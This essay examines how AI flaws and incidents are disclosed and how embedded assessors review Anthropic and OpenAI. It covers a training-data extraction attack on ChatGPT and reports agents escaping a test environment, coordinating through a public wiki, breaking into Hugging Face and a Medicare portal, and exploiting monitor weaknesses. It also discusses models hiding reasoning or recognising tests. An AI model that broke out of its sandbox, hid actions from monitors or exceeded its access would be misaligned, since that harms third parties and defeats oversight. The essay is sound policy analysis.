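Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text word for word. If that text includes someone's e-mail address and phone number, a stranger may be able to get the model to repeat them. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they could make ChatGPT do this, although its chatbot training seemed to prevent it. They recovered more than ten thousand memorised passages for about $200.

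To prove that ChatGPT had memorised the passages and was not inventing plausible text, the researchers gathered about nine terabytes of public internet text older than ChatGPT and searched it for exact matches. A long passage that matched word for word was almost certainly memorised.

According to the team's account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr was working on a different paper on 11 July when he noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely. The team did not understand what he had found until 31 July, when a first analysis matched the output to a public dataset. The researchers sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August and then discussed the details with the company. They published on 28 November, after a 90-day delay that they describe as standard.

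If the team had sent OpenAI a short private warning on 31 July, the repair could have started a month earlier, while the team finished the paper. The team considered its report quick, and the full draft gave OpenAI more information than a hurried message would have.

After publication, journalists at 404 Media tried the method on ChatGPT, which refused the request. This was a sign that the repair had worked, at least against that method, whereas outsiders' failure to repeat a published evaluation counts against the evaluation. A reporter at The Decoder wrote that he still got the result from the same model through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so the repair may not have reached every copy of the model.

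Outsiders can still check parts of the work. The paper prints 100 of the longest memorised passages, and anyone can look for them on the internet. Other researchers can also repeat the team's experiments on models that anyone can download. But to confirm that ChatGPT once produced the passages, later readers depend on the team's records and on OpenAI, which had the details before the method stopped working.

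### Why the procedure fits AI badly

With ordinary software, a company can often correct the faulty code and send out an update. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues distinguish an exploit, a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. OpenAI could block the exploit by filtering certain requests or training the model to refuse them, but neither measure would remove the memorised text from the model, so a different attack might still extract it. Nasr, Rando and colleagues later developed two attacks that undid a model's safety training and recovered thousands of pieces of training data (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, 2025).

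Someone who finds a flaw in a model may publish it in good faith after a repair that leaves the underlying weakness in place. But if they waited for a complete fix, users might go years without knowing that the model could leak what it had learned.

AI failures are also often a matter of chance. Suppose a prompt makes a model reveal private data 2 per cent of the time. An engineer who tries it 20 times has a 67 per cent chance (0.98^20) of seeing no leak, and may dismiss the report as a mistake. A good report therefore gives the number of tries and the model's settings. After the repair, the engineer needs 149 tries without a failure to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is now below 2 per cent.

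Coordination is especially important when one flaw affects several companies, according to ISO. The attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other commercial model that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried, but every model they had studied had memorised some of its training data. They therefore sent drafts to the makers of the public models in their paper too. If five developers share a flaw, the finder needs a contact at each and a publication date that suits all of them. Waiting for the slowest developer to fix the flaw keeps users uninformed for longer, but publishing sooner exposes that developer's users to attack.

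The shared weakness may also lie outside the models. In 2026 a model that the security company Irregular was testing reached the internet because of a misconfigured test environment and got into an outside website. OpenAI reports that the same environment had produced related incidents with other developers' models, so Irregular had to inform several companies as well as the website's owner.

Searching for a flaw may itself breach the developer's terms of service. A researcher who tries to defeat a model's safeguards can look like a customer with bad intentions, and may lose her account or face a legal threat. She may then decide to say nothing, or publish anonymously without warning the developer.

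### Standard reports, legal protection and shared routing

Longpre and colleagues proposed remedies for these problems in a 2025 paper on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI. They called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for routing reports to everyone affected.

A standard report form would help most with failures that occur by chance, if it included fields for the model version, the settings and the number of tries. For legal protection, a developer would promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Those rules are difficult to write, because a promise that covered every attempt to extract dangerous information would also help people who wanted to use it. With shared routing, a researcher could report a flaw once, and the system would pass the report to every developer whose model might have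 the same flaw. This would save time, but records of unrepaired flaws in many models would be an attractive target for thieves.

OpenAI's 2025 policy has some of these features. It specifies the contents of a report, and it allows OpenAI to pass information to public bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, if a vendor does not consent to publication. But it covers flaws that OpenAI finds, and does not protect a researcher who finds a flaw in ChatGPT.

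A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI said the industry still had no explicit rules on how developers should disclose misalignment, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company said it wanted to write such rules with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and that it was working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

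### Who knew what about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

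| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders | Agents had caused an outage in an internal system; the leaders of the response did not know about the messages |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face | An intruder had entered its systems |
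| 16 July | The public | An autonomous AI system had attacked Hugging Face, which did not know what model was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security team | Someone or something was misusing internal credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI was responsible |
| 5 August | A security conference | OpenAI's account of how events unfolded |
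| 26 August | The public | OpenAI's full technical report, and a separate one by outside researchers |

For several days, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it and OpenAI had the records of the agents responsible, but neither company had connected the two. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's public post about the attack had been online for four days by then, so publication alone had not been enough for OpenAI to recognize its own agents' involvement.

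By 8 July, OpenAI had told JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited first, about one of the flaws. This was ordinary disclosure of a flaw, made before OpenAI understood that it had a much larger incident. OpenAI's technical report also describes other third parties that needed warning because the agents had used their exposed credentials.

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote OpenAI's admission that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The team that noticed the agents in May had information that the leaders of the July response lacked, so the failure was partly one of internal communication.

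Incidents require different evidence from flaws. Nobody should repeat a break-in to prove it happened, so an outside investigator has to work from logs and other records. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research worked this way for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI set the terms of their review and limited it to roughly the week around the breach. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

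Fortune also reports that OpenAI agents had earlier used a German wiki as a message board. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Outside researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the site, and inferred that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. This is indirect evidence of what the employees knew. OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only in September, after Reuters had reported it, and said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for such reports, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. US senator Richard Blumenthal then wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to complain that the agents had made a more significant effort to evade safeguards than the company had disclosed (Blumenthal, 2026).

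### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for other misbehaviour and found a case in Australia. On 18 June, US time, an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached public and non-public files after the portal refused it some information. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

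Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on government e-mails and text messages released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, Australian time, the company e-mailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. The e-mail described what the model had been able to do and offered supporting evidence.

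Nobody at the agency noticed the e-mail for almost 36 hours. Its security staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The responsible minister's office learned of it on 17 September, and the prime minister's office on 19 September.

OpenAI took up to 55 days after the break-in to record it internally, and another 29 days to send the e-mail. The government then took five days to close the portal and nine to inform the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". On these figures his complaint is fair, although his own government also lost some time.

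The trouble arose partly because one e-mail had to report both a flaw and an incident. The address was sensible for reporting a flaw, since the agency's technicians could use the e-mail to confirm and repair it. But senior officials needed to know at once that a foreign company's AI had entered a government system. Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said that reports should be timely, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's was not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Government sources nevertheless thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law. A government taskforce is looking for gaps in the reporting rules, and ministers plan to pass an AI safety law in 2027.

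### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Several American states have set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois also requires developers to report serious incidents.

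If such deadlines had applied to the Medicare case and started on 12 August, the developer would have had to report by 15 August under New York's law and by 27 August under California's. But these laws concern severe harm or danger, and may well not cover a break-in that exposed health statistics. The reports also go to the state, so a developer could meet its deadline without telling the organisation whose system its agent had entered.

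The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the German wiki incident fits neither category neatly. Nobody was hurt and the agents were using a public site, but the incident was an early sign that they could organise themselves outside their tests.

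On 16 September OpenAI announced its own deadlines for disclosing cases of misalignment. Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a possible case to the safety and alignment teams (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer and have no stated deadline. An employee who thinks an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders if overruled.

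The Hugging Face and Medicare cases both involved third parties, so they would probably have gone on the slow track. The fixed deadlines should still matter for incidents inside the company. OpenAI published six such incidents along with the procedure, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered them. By then, OpenAI had known about the most recent for 38 days and about some others for 114 days.

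Any deadline that runs from discovery also depends on whose knowledge counts. One OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the team's messages. If the reporting period starts only when senior staff understand an event's importance, a company with poor internal communication gets more time. If it starts with the first odd log entry, regulators will receive many false alarms. A reasonable rule would start the period when any employee has enough information to suspect a reportable incident, and let the company correct its first report later.

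### Early publication or delay

The main reason to publish early is that other people may be at risk. Hugging Face went public before it knew who had attacked it or whether customers' data was affected, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It also advised other organisations to have a capable AI model ready on their own computers, because commercial models had refused to help it analyse the attack. People could act on this advice without knowing that the attacker was OpenAI's. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber intelligence agency, had published a summary of the Hugging Face incident by 24 July, but it did not hear about the Medicare portal until 15 September.

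Another reason OpenAI gives for publishing quickly is that other developers may soon encounter the same behaviour in their own models and can look for it. OpenAI now publishes some reports before fully correcting the behaviour. Early publication also makes it harder for a company to wait until an embarrassing episode no longer matters.

The case for delaying disclosure is strongest while the flaw is unfixed. If OpenAI had announced the Medicare break-in on 10 September, anyone could have looked for the same weakness in the portal, which stayed online for another five days. Early accounts may also be wrong, for example when investigators do not yet know which systems an agent reached. Victims may want to warn their own users first, and a public statement could interfere with a police inquiry.

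But victims can want silence for longer than safety requires. On 18 September, after the portal had gone offline, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. His staff were still checking that the agent had done nothing else, which justified a short wait. But a veto with no time limit would have let a government department decide when the public learned of its own weak security.

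None of these arguments justifies delaying a private warning. OpenAI needed some time to confirm what it had found among billions of runs, but it could have sent Services Australia a provisional message within days of 12 August. For four weeks it left the agency unaware of a flaw that another AI agent or a human attacker might have found.

How long to wait before publishing is harder to decide. A fixed period, such as the 90 days in the ChatGPT case, gives a company a clear reason to hurry but may end before a difficult repair is ready. Under its policy for flaws in other companies' software, OpenAI sets no fixed date and usually waits for the vendor's consent. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor fails to act diligently. This is more flexible, but because OpenAI decides what counts as diligent, a vendor cannot be sure how long it has. A fixed date with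 a limited extension for companies that can show progress would keep most of the pressure while reducing the risk of publishing before a repair is ready.

Companies that report more incidents risk looking worse than those that keep quiet. OpenAI warned that the six cases it disclosed were individual instances and did not show how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents, though months after they happened. As long as each developer chooses what to report and when, the number of published incidents is a poor guide to whose models are safest.

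## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers choose which incidents to publish, but an outsider with access to their internal records can look for problems they missed or left out. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outsiders some of this access since 2025. In autumn 2026, both agreed to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. These assessors see much more than readers of a system card do, but the public usually has to accept their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

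### METR's 2025 review of a sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its report covered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic relied on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

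Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on this argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and its evidence that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.

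Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure is a problem because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down. METR asked for details, which someone who had read only the published report would not have known to do. Anthropic then looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

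METR also wanted to compare Anthropic's answers with those of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, so much of its evidence was what the company had told it.

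METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It listed nine minor disagreements and three significant ones, but thought none of them changed the conclusion. Anthropic had argued that a model would need to plan any deception in its written reasoning, where monitors could catch it. METR replied that training could make hiding bad aims almost instinctive, so the model would need no written plan. METR also said that a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, which would weaken the alignment tests Anthropic relied on. Its third significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how complicated it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or training data.

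An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and Anthropic addressed many of them before publication. This improved the report, but the final list therefore understates METR's initial objections. METR published both sets of numbers, so readers can see the difference.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge its redactions. METR found them small, clearly marked and justified on balance. Only two affected METR's assessment, and both concerned technical differences between models. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes.

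METR's later reviews were sometimes less favourable. In May 2026 METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

### Four companies and a right to leave quietly

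Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

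METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but did not have the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise any private information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its private information. Readers would have seen the same list of four companies if a fifth had withdrawn after seeing a worrying private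 report, though there is no sign that this happened.

METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced how it designed the exercise and which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An assessor that takes no fee can't lose one by offending a company, as an accountant might, but it can still lose the access it needs to do the assessment.

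### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires more access to private information than AAL-1, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader assessment of the company's risks. At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less for granted, and at AAL-4 the auditor should be able to rule out material deception by the company.

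Suppose a developer claims that it monitors everything its AI agents do inside the company. The table shows one way an auditor might check this claim at each level.

| Level | What the auditor might do |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the monitoring policy, question staff, and examine logs that the company supplies for one model |
| AAL-2 | Choose which logs to examine, and look for teams that run agents outside the monitoring system |
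| AAL-3 | Reconstruct the agents' activity from independent records, such as those of the computers they run on |
| AAL-4 | Establish that the company has not falsified those records or hidden some of its computers |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. METR's 2025 review fits that level well. METR saw private documents and questioned Anthropic's answers, which few assessors had been able to do, but it studied one argument about two models and took many of the company's statements on trust. The Frontier Risk Report was a step towards AAL-2 because it examined companies rather than single models, although the companies still supplied much of the evidence.

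Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from demand for such audits. The paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

### The September pledges and the White House Accord

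On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, Anthropic promised to give such evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's phrase as "employee-like access".

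Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This promise is weaker than Altman's, because a company could claim to have kept it by having an outsider test one safety control for a month, without giving anyone the access an employee has.

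The companies and the assessors then had to agree who would control publication. Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes seven principles, including OpenAI's request for time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

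### Anthropic's three tiers

The next day Anthropic announced a system with three tiers of access. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Assessors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. Assessors in the highest tier also get access similar to an employee's.

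METR is the only assessor in the highest tier. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk. The six do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

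METR may publish findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or set its examiners' powers.

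### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and did not let its devices leave the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page private report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not disclose on their own that it had done so. OpenAI said it had repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

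On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a separate task. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

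METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating earns rewards. METR will have access to saved versions of the model, records of its attempts, and the warnings that OpenAI's monitors raised. It sets its own priorities within this run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a wider test of the monitors, but have not settled its scope.

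Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will study the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in trained models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and must approve each member of the team. Transluce will report publicly if OpenAI refuses a request for more access.

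Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. The arrangement looks much like contract work to thezvi, who also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An organisation that helps improve a model is poorly placed to assess it independently later.

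The table compares the scope of these agreements and the rules on publication.

| Assessor and company | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories, which METR may criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about covert misbehaviour | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
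| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Results on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI |

Transluce's public report cannot include results about internal models, which is a serious limit because a developer's newest and least tested models are often internal. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and can act on problems left out of the public report, but the public would have no way of knowing whether it did.

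Apollo's rule on interviews also limits what readers will learn. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the logs are incomplete, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's account. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing false rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish true statements that are hard to prove.

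### The first detailed reports from Anthropic

On 5 November METR published two documents based on private information from Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said they came from a separate project that began before the embedded arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

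METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how quickly the company's models are improving, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

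*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

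Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and kept its main conclusions. But it wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. Another expert might therefore interpret the same evidence differently, but the redactions prevent outsiders from examining it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal.

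METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR found good reasons to dismiss several plausible obstacles or had too little evidence to judge.

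McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially harmful and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk that worries METR. This is a plausible reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a second assessor bound by the same confidentiality rules.

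The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is less favourable to Anthropic. METR agreed with the company that its models posed a low catastrophic risk in mid-July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Whether these assessments are compliance audits

METR's 2025 review judged whether Anthropic's argument about sabotage was sound. It was not a compliance audit, because METR had no stated requirement to check Anthropic against. The Frontier Risk Report measured risk rather than compliance.

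METR's November review comes closest to a compliance audit. METR considered whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold that the company had set. But METR's conclusion, "plausible", is too weak for either of the accounting profession's grades of assurance. An auditor would have had to reach a firmer conclusion or state that the evidence did not allow one. The review is also not an opinion on whether Anthropic did everything its policy required.

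The newer arrangement at Anthropic could lead to a compliance audit, because METR may examine the company's practices and publish its findings. METR could choose, for example, to check each release against the tests that Anthropic's safety framework requires.

OpenAI's agreements give assessors less opportunity to check compliance. thezvi objects that none of them covers what he regards as an evaluator's main job, checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For instance, OpenAI has promised to publish straightforward cases of misalignment within six business days. An auditor could take every case that employees flagged in a given month, find out when each was ready for disclosure, and compare that date with the publication date. None of the four announced scopes requires an assessor to do this.

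The assessments can still be useful, because Apollo may discover that a model is covertly working against OpenAI, which an auditor with a checklist would miss. But a good report from Apollo is not evidence that OpenAI keeps its promises. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a check of whether developers keep theirs.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics also say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well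 deter an employee with a complaint about managers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and gives each organisation different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own documents support its main points. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower in scope than METR had proposed.

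OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they can use a formal process to get statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI intends to give Transluce broader access in a follow-up assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

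Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed reject this defence. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. He also argues that OpenAI wants to quietly abandon Altman's promise. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company.

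thezvi writes that OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed the three over inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration, and he leaves open whether this was justified. Former employees in a dispute with a company may judge it harshly, and their account of its motives is hard to verify. Their claim about access is easier to check, and the published terms bear it out. OpenAI's agreements may be a reasonable first step, but they give assessors less than Altman promised. The dismissals could also make other employees more cautious with outside assessors, even when OpenAI has approved the conversation.

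### What a small team can check

Access is of little use if assessors don't have time to read what they find. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks provide about 28 person-weeks of work. Apollo's six people would provide roughly 100 person-weeks over four months if all worked full time. That is a large effort to assess four claims about models' behaviour, but a small one to assess a company that runs billions of agent sessions.

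Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects METR to spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's documents and to miss problems in those it has no time to read. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people have been asking for.

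AI can speed up the reading, but it also introduces errors. During the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood's small team had only six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A small team can manage this by checking the few results its conclusion depends on and stating which records nobody read.

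The company's power to choose its assessors is a subtler problem than the size of the team. METR, Apollo and Transluce have good reputations, and METR's work has not been uniformly favourable to Anthropic. But other groups can see who gets invited. An organisation that hopes for future access may soften its criticism without being asked, much as an audit firm may when the client it audits pays its fees. Companies would have less influence if an outside body assigned the assessors, or if agreements lasted several years and companies could not end them over an unfavourable report.

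Even so, access has let outside assessors do valuable work that they could not have done from published documents. In 2025 METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Opus 4. In summer 2026 two researchers found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from it. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was higher than the 1.7 in an earlier system card because METR included models that the public had never seen.

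The redactions reduce the value of that access more for the public than for the company. Anthropic can read METR's full reasoning and act on it, while a legislator must decide whether to trust METR. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. It would set standards for AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation. If its inspectors could read the unredacted evidence, they could check METR's conclusions against it without revealing Anthropic's methods to competitors. Until such a body exists, a company could invite a second assessor to examine the same private evidence independently and publish whether it agrees with the first.
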